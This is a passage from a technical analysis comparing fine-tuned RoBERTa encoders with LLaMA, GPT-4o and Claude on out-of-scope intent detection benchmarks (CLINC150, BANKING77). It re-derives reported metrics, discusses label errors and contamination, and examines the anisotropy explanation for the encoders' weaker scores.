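The gap is large, but it comes from a single domain. Liu and colleagues did not run RoBERTa on the travel intents or with few labels, and they give no learning rate or number of epochs for it. They trained LLaMA at a learning rate of 0.0001. If they used the same rate for RoBERTa, it was probably too high for training that updates all of a model's weights.

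The MSP result is the strangest. With MSP, a RoBERTa trained on the labels scored lower on these queries than a frozen LLaMA-7B, which got 0.720 even though it can hardly produce the class names.

The best independent check comes from Zhang and colleagues (2021), who fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on ten intents from one CLINC150 domain and held out five similar ones. They rejected queries by MSP, trying three learning rates and four training lengths. They report OOS recall $R$ and precision $P$ but no AUROC. With $N$ OOS test queries, however, the number of in-scope queries wrongly rejected is

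$$\text{false alarms} = N R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

The last column of the next table averages the share of in-scope queries accepted and the share of OOS queries rejected, which gives a low estimate of the AUROC.

| In-scope intents | Labelled queries per intent | OOS recall | False-alarm rate | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking | 5 | 78.4% | 15% | 0.82 |
| CLINC150 banking | 10 | 86.4% | 23% | 0.82 |
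| CLINC150 credit cards | 5 | 86.8% | 35% | 0.76 |
| CLINC150 credit cards | 10 | 83.9% | 19% | 0.83 |
| BANKING77 | 5 | 83.1% | 52% | 0.66 |
| BANKING77 | 10 | 79.1% | 34% | 0.73 |

On CLINC150's banking intents, a smaller RoBERTa trained on five labels per intent reached at least about 0.82 with MSP, compared with 0.670 for the RoBERTa-large trained on all the labels. LLaMA-7B trained on five labels per intent got 0.873 with MSP. The two splits differ, and Zhang and colleagues raised their encoder's score by choosing the threshold using queries from the held-out intents, but lowered it by picking held-out intents that are easy to confuse with the known ones. The 0.670 figure therefore probably exaggerates LLaMA's lead over RoBERTa.

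Some of the encoders' weakness is real, though. When Zhang and colleagues moved from five labels per intent to the full training data, RoBERTa became more confident on queries from the held-out intents, so MSP may get worse with more labels. They don't report full-data scores, so we don't know how large this effect is. They also masked the words that confusable intents share, and RoBERTa still made most of the same mistakes. One masked query about when a water bill was due kept little more than "what day" and "my water", and RoBERTa assigned it to "bill balance" with a confidence of 0.84. On BANKING77, an encoder trained with five labels per intent rejected about half of the valid queries.

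*Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) also tests encoders on CLINC150's banking domain separately, but it doesn't measure near shifts because it keeps all 15 of the domain's intents in scope and uses the dataset's general OOS queries.

### Possible reasons for the low RoBERTa score

One possible cause is that the covariance matrix was estimated from too few texts. Liu and colleagues compute their distances from the validation set, which has 20 queries per intent, so the known banking intents supply only about 150 texts, while a RoBERTa-large embedding has 1,024 dimensions.

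In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on ROSTD with five queries per intent and varied the number of texts used to estimate the covariance. With the same training setup, the AUROC was 0.850 with 60 texts and 0.989 with 30,000. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 texts.

Since a new assistant doesn't have 30,000 texts, Talur and colleagues mix the estimate $\Sigma$ with a simple matrix that has the same average variance in all $d$ directions:

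$$\Sigma' = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, this correction raised the AUROC on SNIPS with five queries per intent from 0.766 to 0.902. It made little difference on the full CLINC150, where 150 intents supply more data, but a large difference on subsets with only a few of those intents. A similar correction might well have raised RoBERTa's AUROC of 0.821.

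The covariance can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa also did badly with cosine distance and MSP, which don't use it. LLaMA-7B has a worse covariance problem, with 4,096 dimensions and the same few texts, but it still scored 0.958.

Liu and colleagues blame RoBERTa's poor scores on anisotropy, meaning that its embeddings all point in nearly the same direction. They found an average cosine similarity between banking queries of 0.9992 for RoBERTa-large and 0.5529 for LLaMA-7B. This explains poor cosine scores for a frozen RoBERTa, but fine-tuning should remove the problem. When Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, the centres of different intents ended up almost exactly at right angles to each other. If the RoBERTa in the banking test still had nearly parallel embeddings after training, the training probably went wrong. Anisotropy also poorly explains a low Mahalanobis score,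 since subtracting the class mean removes any component that all the embeddings share.

Another possible cause of RoBERTa's deficit is the type of tuning, because RoBERTa had a classification layer while LLaMA learned to write class names. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diversity-grounded Channel Prototypical Learning for Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection*, on the same banking and travel domains but again without an encoder. With all the labels, LLaMA-7B with a classification layer matched the generative version on banking (both had a cosine AUROC of 0.964) and beat it on travel (0.996 against 0.978). With five labels per intent, the generative version was better on banking (0.962 against 0.924). The type of tuning therefore doesn't explain RoBERTa's deficit with full data, which leaves the model itself or its training recipe.

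### The frozen encoder beside GPT-4o

Sali and Toraman call their baseline fine-tuned, but its encoder, a compressed RoBERTa, stayed frozen. The baseline rejects any query if its confidence is below 0.9. With half of the intents known, its out-of-scope F1 was 70.4 on CLINC150 and 61.1 on BANKING77.

The same cut-off has very different effects on different datasets. The baseline rejected 42.5% of the OOS queries on BANKING77 and 85.6% on the insurance queries, where it had only about five training queries per intent and was presumably less confident about everything. Its OOS F1 on the insurance queries was 79.4, close to the 80.3 that GPT-4o got from the intent names. On BANKING77, its F1 on the known intents was 92.7, so a stricter threshold could probably have caught many more OOS queries while lowering that score only modestly.

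The BANKING77 figures also can't both be right. F1 is highest when every rejection is correct, so

$$F_1 \le \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

With a recall of 42.5%, F1 can be at most 59.6, even when averaged over three runs. The error is small and makes the encoder look slightly better than it is.

Wang and colleagues list fully fine-tuned encoders that score much higher, with 91.95 for KNN-CL on CLINC150 and 81.18 for UniNL on BANKING77. The CLINC150 comparison needs care because the systems in that table seem to have been evaluated on different test sets. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of in-scope accuracy and OOS recall, so one can calculate the share of test queries that were OOS from these three figures.

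| CLINC150, half of intents known | In-scope accuracy | OOS recall | Overall accuracy | Implied OOS share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.40 | 37.29 | 59.84 | 50% |
| KNN-CL | 88.53 | 91.57 | 90.33 | 59% |
| UniNL | 95.79 | 80.03 | 90.95 | 31% |

Holding out half of CLINC150's intents gives 2,250 test queries from known intents and 2,250 from held-out ones, so OOS queries make up 50% of the test. Adding the dataset's 1,000 general OOS queries raises that share to 59%, and using only the general queries lowers it to 31%. These shares match the three results almost exactly, so ChatGPT seems to have been tested only on held-out intents (near shifts), UniNL only on the general queries, and KNN-CL on a mixture. This favours the encoders, since the general queries are easier to reject.

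For KNN-CL, at least, we can correct for the share of OOS queries. Its recall and F1 imply that it rejected about 11% of in-scope queries. At the same error rates, with equal numbers of in-scope and OOS queries, its F1 would be about 90.4. GPT-4o got 84.5 with intent names and 90.6 with ten examples per intent, so its lead of 14 to 20 points over the frozen baseline on CLINC150 mostly or entirely disappears when it is compared with KNN-CL instead.

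BANKING77 gives a cleaner comparison, because UniNL's results imply the same OOS share as ChatGPT's. UniNL's 81.2 is about 10 points above GPT-4o with intent names and 12 points above it with ten examples. KNN-CL's results contain an error, since its overall accuracy is lower than both its in-scope accuracy and its OOS recall. Sali and Toraman held out different intents and used only ten test queries per intent, so gaps of a few points mean little. Even so, their baseline clearly understates what a fine-tuned encoder can do. The best versions of their combined system still score higher than the published encoders on both datasets (96.2 and 85.9).

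### False alarms in the Claude comparison

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much higher OOS recall than RoBERTa (85.6% against 58.1%). The F1 scores, 85.0 and 73.0, are enough to work out how many valid queries each system turned away. Solving the definition of F1 for precision gives

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}$$

This is 0.73 × 0.581 / (1.162 − 0.73) ≈ 0.98 for RoBERTa and 0.85 × 0.856 / (1.712 − 0.85) ≈ 0.84 for Claude. The test set has 1,000 OOS queries and 4,500 in-scope ones.

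| | RoBERTa-base | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OOS queries accepted | 419 | 144 |
| In-scope queries rejected | about 11 | about 158 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| In-scope queries given the wrong intent | about 169 | about 328 |

Claude rejected about 14 times as many valid queries as RoBERTa. RoBERTa hardly ever rejected a valid query, so it is unlikely to have caught most of the OOS queries.

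RoBERTa probably misses so many OOS queries because only 250 of its 15,250 training queries were OOS examples. Larson and colleagues trained BERT on the same mixture in 2019 and got an OOS recall of 59.2%, almost the same as RoBERTa's. With 100 OOS examples instead of 250, BERT's recall was 40.3%. When they trained it without OOS examples and rejected queries it classified with low confidence, recall was 52.3%.

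Podolskiy and colleagues tested RoBERTa on the same 5,500 queries but scored each one, so they could also report recall at a higher false-alarm rate. When the threshold rejects 5% of in-scope queries, RoBERTa catches 92.7% of the OOS queries with the Mahalanobis distance and 87.5% with MSP. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa-base caught 87.7% at the same rate with the Mahalanobis distance. All three figures are higher than Claude's 85.6%, but they come with 225 false alarms, compared with Claude's 158 (3.5%). The published results don't include recall at 3.5%, so we can't tell which system is better at equal false-alarm rates. Still, the 27-point gap seems to come mostly from the difference in operating points.

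A fair comparison would be easy to run. Claude's operating point is fixed, so the encoder's threshold has to be set to match Claude's false-alarm rate. If RoBERTa gives each query a Mahalanobis score, a threshold that rejects the 105 least ID-like of CLINC150's 3,000 in-scope validation queries gives a false-alarm rate of about 3.5%. Setting the threshold this way needs no OOS queries, so it would also work for a new assistant. The next step is to compare OOS recall on the same test set and check that the false-alarm rates there are still close. With 1,000 OOS queries, the 95% margin of error on Claude's recall is about 2 points, so a difference of a point or two would be weak evidence that either model is better.

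Comparing whole curves instead of single points requires a score from the prompted model as well. For CLINC150, *Take One Step at a Time to Know Incremental Utility of Demonstration* (2023) uses the probability of the label the model chose. Its prompted models rarely answered "oos", apparently because all the examples in the prompt had in-scope labels, so the paper changed the answer to "oos" whenever that probability fell below a set threshold.

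Claude's operating point may still be better for a given business, since accepting an OOS query is usually worse than rejecting a valid one. Claude also made fewer scope errors in total on this test set (302 against 430). But 18% of these queries are OOS, and RoBERTa makes fewer errors once that share falls below about 11%. If accepting an OOS query is three times as bad as rejecting a valid one, RoBERTa does better only below about 4%.

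### Label errors

Label errors are a bigger concern on BANKING77 than on CLINC150. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) used two automated methods to flag over 1,400 of the 10,003 training queries (14%) as possibly mislabeled. Removing the flagged queries raised their classifier's F1 by 4.5%.

The true error rate is probably lower than 14%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, ran a similar search on ten other datasets and had people check the flagged labels, of which only 51% were wrong. At that rate, about 7% of BANKING77's training labels would be wrong. That is still a lot for a near-shift test, because a mislabelled query can easily belong to one of the held-out intents.

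Label errors can favour either side, depending on the kind of error. Random errors mainly hurt systems that learn from the labels. If a known intent's training data contains queries that belong to a held-out intent, a detector trained on that data learns to accept such queries. Nearest-neighbour scores with $k=1$ are the most vulnerable. A model that sees only the intent names avoids this problem.

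Consistent errors have the opposite effect. If the annotators regularly put one sort of question under an unexpected intent, a fine-tuned encoder learns their habit, while a prompted model relies on the ordinary meaning of the intent's name and loses points for a reasonable answer. This may be why GPT-4o did poorly on BANKING77, as Sali and Toraman suspect. Nobody seems to have rerun encoders and large models on corrected labels, so it is unclear which effect is larger. Differences of two or three points on this dataset should probably count as ties.

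In CLINC150, some in-scope queries are labelled OOS and some OOS queries are labelled in-scope. Besides the weather request wrongly labelled OOS, Podolskiy and colleagues found a question about the actress Jennifer Aniston's age assigned to the intent for asking the assistant's own age. A detector that classifies both queries correctly is marked wrong on both.

### Benchmark text in the training data

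Large models may have been trained on the test queries. Larson and colleagues released CLINC150 in September 2019, and BANKING77 followed in March 2020. BERT and RoBERTa are older than both datasets, so their pretraining can't have included them. The LLaMA models, GPT-4o and Claude are newer and were trained on large collections of web text, which could easily include a public dataset with its labels.

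Exposure to the benchmark data during pretraining can only favour the large models. A model that has memorised BANKING77 might recognise a query, recall its original label and notice that the label is missing from the list in the prompt. It would then reject the query without judging whether any of the listed intents fits.

No one has directly measured how much contamination helps, but some indirect evidence suggests the effect is small. ChatGPT is newer than both datasets, but with half of BANKING77's intents known it rejected only 22% of the OOS queries. Sali and Toraman's three sets of queries from real assistants are a better check because they were not public. Given only the intents' names, GPT-4o had an average OOS F1 of 81.1 on these private sets and 82.2 on the three public ones. The private data may be easier or harder for other reasons, so this doesn't rule out contamination, but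 large-scale memorisation should have produced a bigger gap.

The older far-shift datasets (20 Newsgroups, SST-2 and IMDB) all appeared well before RoBERTa, so the encoders' pretraining data could also have included those texts.

### Hard queries written by ChatGPT

Held-out intents are a limited source of difficult queries, because a random split may not hold out any intent that resembles a known one. Li, Larson and Leach (2024), whose work Sali and Toraman cite, used ChatGPT to generate OOS queries that are close to the known intents. This takes little work and gives a harder test than CLINC150's general queries.

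Such a test could favour either side. If ChatGPT also labels which of its queries are out of scope, the labels depend on where a language model draws the boundaries of each intent, and a prompted model from the same family is likely to draw them in similar places. ChatGPT's record on BANKING77 is a good reason to have people check its labels. On the other hand, generated queries may be tidier or more uniform than what customers type. A distance score could then reject them because of their style rather than because the request is new, which would help encoders and any other embedding-based detector.

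Human writers have trouble with this task too, as CLINC150's crowd workers did. The safest hard test so far is probably Zhang and colleagues' split of CLINC150's banking and credit-card intents. People wrote the queries, and the labels predate the split, so neither a language model nor an encoder influenced which ones count as OOS. But Zhang and colleagues ran only encoders on it, and LLaMA's results come from a different split of the same banking queries.

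## Whether scale itself makes the difference

LLaMA-7B has about 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, but the two models also differ in training method and training data. Any of these differences could explain part of LLaMA-7B's lead in near-shift scores.

### What else changes between RoBERTa and LLaMA

The table lists what changes when a researcher replaces RoBERTa-large with LLaMA-7B in the usual set-up, and which comparisons keep each item the same.

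| | RoBERTa-large | LLaMA-7B | Comparisons that hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 355 million | 7 billion | OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA2-7B; paired encoders and decoders |
| Training text | About 160 gigabytes | About a trillion tokens, or several terabytes | Paired encoders and decoders |
| Objective | Fill in masked words | Predict the next token | The four LLaMA sizes; RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large |
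| Reading direction | Both ways | Left to right | The four LLaMA sizes; RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large |
| Pooling | First token | Last token | The four LLaMA sizes |
| Tuning | Classification layer | Class names, through LoRA | Frozen models; LLaMA-7B tuned in both ways |

The four frozen LLaMAs are the best evidence for scale because they differ only in size and, in part, training text. Meta trained the 7B and 13B models on 1 trillion tokens and the 30B and 65B models on 1.4 trillion. The big jump on held-out intents came between 30B and 65B, so extra data doesn't explain it. However, this is only one jump in one family of models.

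Other comparisons of size show little or no gain. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large was no better than RoBERTa-base on unseen classes, and the likelihood ratio performed about the same with Llama 2 7B and 13B. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1-70B also came within a point of one another on CLINC150 when they checked one proposed intent at a time.

### Models of equal size

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three decoder-only models of about 7 billion parameters on the known CLINC150 banking intents. The table shows each model's AUROC on the held-out intents, with the amount of pretraining text in the second column.

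| Model | Training text | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.18 trillion tokens | 0.921 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.922 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1 trillion | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.936 | 0.930 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 trillion | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.944 | 0.937 |

The order is the same for all four scores. With Mahalanobis distance, the share of in-distribution and out-of-distribution pairs ranked the wrong way round (1 minus the AUROC) falls from 7.9% for OPT to 3.3% for LLaMA2, and from 10.4% for the frozen LLaMA-7B to 4.9% for the frozen 65B model. Better training at a constant size reduced errors by a slightly larger proportion than a ninefold increase in size did, although the first comparison uses tuned models and the second uses frozen ones.

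The fine-tuned RoBERTa-large in the same study had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.821, which is 0.146 below LLaMA2-7B. OPT, which is the same size as LLaMA2-7B, scored 0.046 lower than it, almost a third of that gap. The rest could come from size, objective, reading direction or the way RoBERTa was tuned.

The models' ranking follows the amount of text they were trained on, but that may not be the cause, because the three models also differ in their sources of text and in details of design. Liu and colleagues note only that the order matches the models' general performance. If detection depends mostly on how good a model is overall, both greater scale and better training can improve it.

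Training after pretraining matters too. When Xiao and Fan used their three versions of LLaMA-2-7B to detect spam text messages, the last token's vector had an average AUROC of 0.62 after masked-word training alone. The average rose to 0.80 when they added contrastive training on unlabelled sentences, and to 0.91 when the contrastive training used labelled pairs instead.

Numerical precision also changes results without changing the parameter count. On SST-2, storing frozen LLaMA-7B's weights as 8-bit integers lowered its cosine AUROC from 0.990 to 0.960, its MSP AUROC from 0.905 to 0.874, and its energy AUROC, already worse than chance, from 0.368 to 0.228. It also pushed the Mahalanobis AUROC below that of RoBERTa-large, although the 8-bit LLaMA takes up about 7 gigabytes, five times as much as RoBERTa-large's 1.4. Liu and colleagues ran this test only on a far shift. The loss could well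 be larger on near shifts, where detection depends on finer differences between embeddings.

### The isotropy explanation

Liu and colleagues attribute LLaMA's lead to the anisotropy of BERT-family models, whose embeddings crowd into a narrow cone. They describe LLaMA's embeddings as isotropic, or spread evenly in all directions, so cosine distance should work well for LLaMA and badly for RoBERTa.

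They measure how tightly the embeddings cluster by the average cosine similarity between pairs of texts. On all of CLINC150, it was 0.9991 for RoBERTa-large and 0.4731 for LLaMA-7B. On the travel queries, it was 0.9989 and 0.5312. They also attribute RoBERTa's mistakes on near shifts to its embeddings lying in a narrow cone. When the account-balance intent was known and the bill-balance intent was held out, RoBERTa accepted most bill-balance queries, such as "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually rejected them, but it accepted "what is the balance on my bills".

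The cone is well documented, but the rest of the explanation is weaker. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found high average cosine similarity between random words in almost every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo.

### Whether LLaMA's embeddings are isotropic

LLaMA's embeddings occupy a much wider cone than RoBERTa's, but an average cosine of 0.5 is still far from isotropic. Ethayarajh's test for isotropy is an average of 0, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions, such as LLaMA-7B's, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. GPT-2's middle layers averaged roughly 0.6, which Ethayarajh counted as a narrow cone. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) puts the average cosine of SBERT, an encoder trained to produce sentence embeddings, at 0.3 to 0.5 and still calls it anisotropic.

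Cones also occur in models that aren't encoders. The most extreme case in Ethayarajh's study was the last layer of GPT-2, a decoder, where two random words had a cosine close to 1. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.9999 in Mamba-130M, a small left-to-right model that isn't a transformer. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found high averages in models of characters, speech and images as well as words. They argue that self-attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on one another, is the cause, because training pushes it to concentrate on a few tokens.

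The width of the cone also depends on training. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 2 7B and a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama to read in both directions and fill in masked words. This raised the average cosine between random words in every layer, so part of the contrast between RoBERTa and LLaMA may come from reading direction and objective rather than size. Liu and colleagues report the average cosine only for LLaMA-7B, so their explanation can't yet account for the difference between the 7B and 65B models.

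A more basic problem is that the average cosine doesn't measure isotropy. A distribution is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction, whatever its mean. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, showed that a perfectly round cloud of points gets an average cosine near 1 if its centre is far from the origin. A cloud centred on the origin gets an average near 0 even if it is stretched into a line. If all the vectors have about the same length,

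$$\text{average cosine} \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + s^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean embedding and $s^2$ is the total variance, summed over all dimensions. For the banking queries, RoBERTa's 0.9992 means that $s$ is about 3% of the distance from the origin to the centre. LLaMA's 0.5529 makes it about 90%. The figures therefore show that RoBERTa's embeddings lie far from the origin relative to their spread. They say nothing about whether the spread is even.

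Rudman and colleagues' IsoScore does measure evenness, from 0 when a single dimension dominates to 1 for a fully isotropic cloud. Every layer of BERT, DistilBERT, GPT and GPT-2 scored below 0.18, so by this measure the encoders and decoders were all very uneven. Liu and colleagues didn't calculate IsoScore. Some recent work, such as *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), uses both measures because they capture different properties.

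### Whether a cone spoils cosine distance

Cosines that are all close to 1 can still separate known from unknown texts, contrary to the usual argument that they carry little information. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector that gives known texts 0.9995 and unknown ones 0.9990 has a perfect AUROC, provided the computer keeps enough decimal places.

One can work out what cosine measures inside a narrow cone. Write two embeddings as $\mu + e$ and $\mu + f$, where $e$ and $f$ are small compared with $\mu$. Then

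$$1 - \cos(\mu + e,\ \mu + f) \approx \frac{\lVert e_\perp - f_\perp \rVert^2}{2\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

where $e_\perp$ and $f_\perp$ are the parts of $e$ and $f$ at right angles to $\mu$. The denominator is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the order. In a narrow cone, cosine therefore ranks pairs almost exactly as ordinary Euclidean distance would, ignoring only differences along $\mu$. That is one direction out of 1,024 in RoBERTa-large.

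The results on far shifts support this. With 20 Newsgroups as ID, frozen RoBERTa-large had a cosine AUROC of 0.998, the same as LLaMA-7B. It scored this high even though newsgroup posts lie within the cone. In frozen RoBERTa-base, a typical post is only a few degrees from the centre of its topic.

On SST-2, though, frozen RoBERTa's AUROC was 0.052 lower with cosine than with the Mahalanobis distance, while LLaMA-7B did equally well with both. A likely cause is uneven variance. If a few dimensions vary much more than the others, they dominate a Euclidean distance, whereas the Mahalanobis distance scales them down. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) similarly found that, on encoders with crowded embeddings, the measures that beat cosine were those that stop a few coordinates from dominating.

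Fine-tuning nearly removes the gap between cosine and Mahalanobis distance for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the tuned RoBERTa-large results that Liu and colleagues take from Zhou and colleagues are 0.962 with cosine and 0.969 with Mahalanobis. The claim that cosine suits LLaMA better is therefore partly true, but it applies mainly to comparisons with frozen encoders.

### Why a cone can't explain a low Mahalanobis score

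RoBERTa-large's AUROC of 0.821 on the banking queries came from the Mahalanobis distance, which a cone by itself can't affect. Suppose every embedding $x$ is changed to $Ax + b$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $b$ any shift. The class mean becomes $A\mu_k + b$ and the covariance matrix becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, so the squared distance becomes

$$(x-\mu_k)^\top A^\top \left(A\Sigma A^\top\right)^{-1} A\,(x-\mu_k) = (x-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_k)$$

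which is the distance before the change. Moving a round cloud far from the origin turns it into a narrow cone but leaves every Mahalanobis distance as it was.

For example, suppose one class has four known texts with embeddings (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), and their variance is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. An unknown text has the embedding (0, 3). Adding 100 to the first coordinate of every embedding raises the average cosine between the known texts to 0.9999, so they lie in a narrower cone than RoBERTa's embeddings do.

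| Text | Before the shift | After the shift | Squared Mahalanobis distance, before and after | Best cosine with another known text, before | Best cosine with another known text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | (2, 0) | (102, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.00000 |
| Known | (−2, 0) | (98, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.00000 |
| Known | (0, 1) | (100, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0.99995 |
| Known | (0, −1) | (100, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0.99995 |
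| Unknown | (0, 3) | (100, 3) | 18 | 1 | 0.99980 |

The Mahalanobis distance separates the unknown text equally well in both cases. Cosine fails before the shift because the unknown text at (0, 3) points in exactly the same direction as the known text at (0, 1), but it ranks the unknown text correctly once the points are in a cone. A cone can also hurt cosine, depending on where the unknown texts lie. For example, an unknown text at (106, 0) would have a cosine of 1 with two of the known texts.

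In practice, the known banking intents supply too few texts for an invertible covariance matrix, a problem that Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) point out in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* also affects measures of isotropy. Mixing in a simpler matrix fixes this, but stretching the space then changes the Mahalanobis distance. Shifting the space still doesn't, because the formula subtracts the class mean first. Since a high average cosine mostly reflects a shift, RoBERTa's low score must have another cause, such as weak training, a poor covariance estimate or embeddings that don't contain the needed distinction.

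It is also unclear whether isotropy is desirable. Rudman and Eickhoff added a penalty to the training loss that makes embeddings more or less isotropic, and tried it with three models on nine fine-tuning tasks. Less isotropy usually improved results, and more isotropy nearly always worsened them. They didn't test detection, but *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) uses the narrow cone for it, treating queries that depart from the cone of familiar inputs as out-of-distribution.

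Subtracting the mean embedding from every text's embedding would help to test whether the cone causes RoBERTa's poor cosine scores. This takes little compute and brings the average cosine close to 0. If the cone is the cause, the scores should rise towards LLaMA's. If they barely change, the cause is uneven variance or missing information.

### Encoders and decoders trained alike

The cleanest way to separate scale from other differences is to train both kinds of model on the same text at the same size. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) did this in *Seq vs Seq* with Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. The two models in each pair share an architecture and training recipe, and differ only in training objective and reading direction.

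The encoders were clearly better at classification. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2% and the 400-million-parameter decoder 88.2%. Weller and colleagues then trained the decoders on another 50 billion tokens with masked words. This improved their retrieval but not their MNLI scores, and the 400-million-parameter decoder reached 41.4 on retrieval against the encoder's 42.2.

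They also predict that an encoder with 3 billion parameters would probably beat the decoders of 7 billion or more that lead the embedding leaderboards. They base this guess on models at most a third the size of that encoder.

The Ettin results also show how much an old training recipe can lower an encoder's scores. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, BERT-large averaged 85.2 and the Ettin encoder of about the same size averaged 90.8. Growing the Ettin encoder from 150 million to 1 billion parameters raised the average only from 88.9 to 91.6. The table doesn't include RoBERTa-large, which is a better model than BERT-large, so the gain over RoBERTa would probably be smaller. Even so, a comparison between an encoder from 2019 and a decoder from 2023 partly reflects four years of progress in training.

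Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text, then fine-tuned them all in the same way on averaged token vectors, with six learning rates and five random seeds for each task. Masked-word training was generally better for classification, and its lead widened as the models grew. Next-token training did as well or better at labelling individual words.

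They also found that models trained on next-token prediction were less sensitive to the learning rate during fine-tuning. This is relevant to RoBERTa's weak score on the banking queries, because a learning rate chosen for LLaMA would be more likely to hurt an encoder's performance than another decoder's.

The two teams disagree about converting decoders into encoders. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got better results by training a model on next-token prediction and then on masked words than by using masked words throughout. Weller and colleagues found that converted decoders remained worse than true encoders, and they attribute the other team's result to its smaller training budget of 100 billion tokens. If they are right, starting with next-token training helps mainly when text or compute is limited.

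Decoders do better in studies of much larger models, but these studies change several things at once. *Advancing Single and Multi-Task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared RoBERTa with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on 20 Newsgroups and MASSIVE, a set of assistant commands with 60 intents. The fully fine-tuned Llama3-70B was the most accurate. But the Llama models were trained to generate the label as text, with five examples in the prompt in the best version, while RoBERTa had a classification layer and little hyperparameter tuning. A 70-billion-parameter model can therefore beat RoBERTa-large, but the study doesn't establish how much of the lead comes from size.

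None of these three studies measured out-of-distribution detection. Their accuracy figures are a poor substitute, because a model can be good at classifying text and bad at detecting out-of-distribution text, or the reverse. Frozen RoBERTa classifies newsgroup posts no better than chance but separates them almost perfectly from other datasets, and fine-tuning reverses much of this.

The Ettin models would make the missing test fairly easy, since Weller and colleagues released all of them. A researcher could take CLINC150's banking and travel domains, hold out half of the intents, and score the text with both frozen models in each pair, using cosine and Mahalanobis distance on averaged token vectors. Comparing the two models in a pair would show the effect of training objective and reading direction, and comparing sizes would show the effect of scale. Tuning both models with the same classification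 layer would test whether fine-tuning hurts encoders more. The largest Ettin models have 1 billion parameters, so the test couldn't explain the jump between LLaMA-30B and LLaMA-65B.
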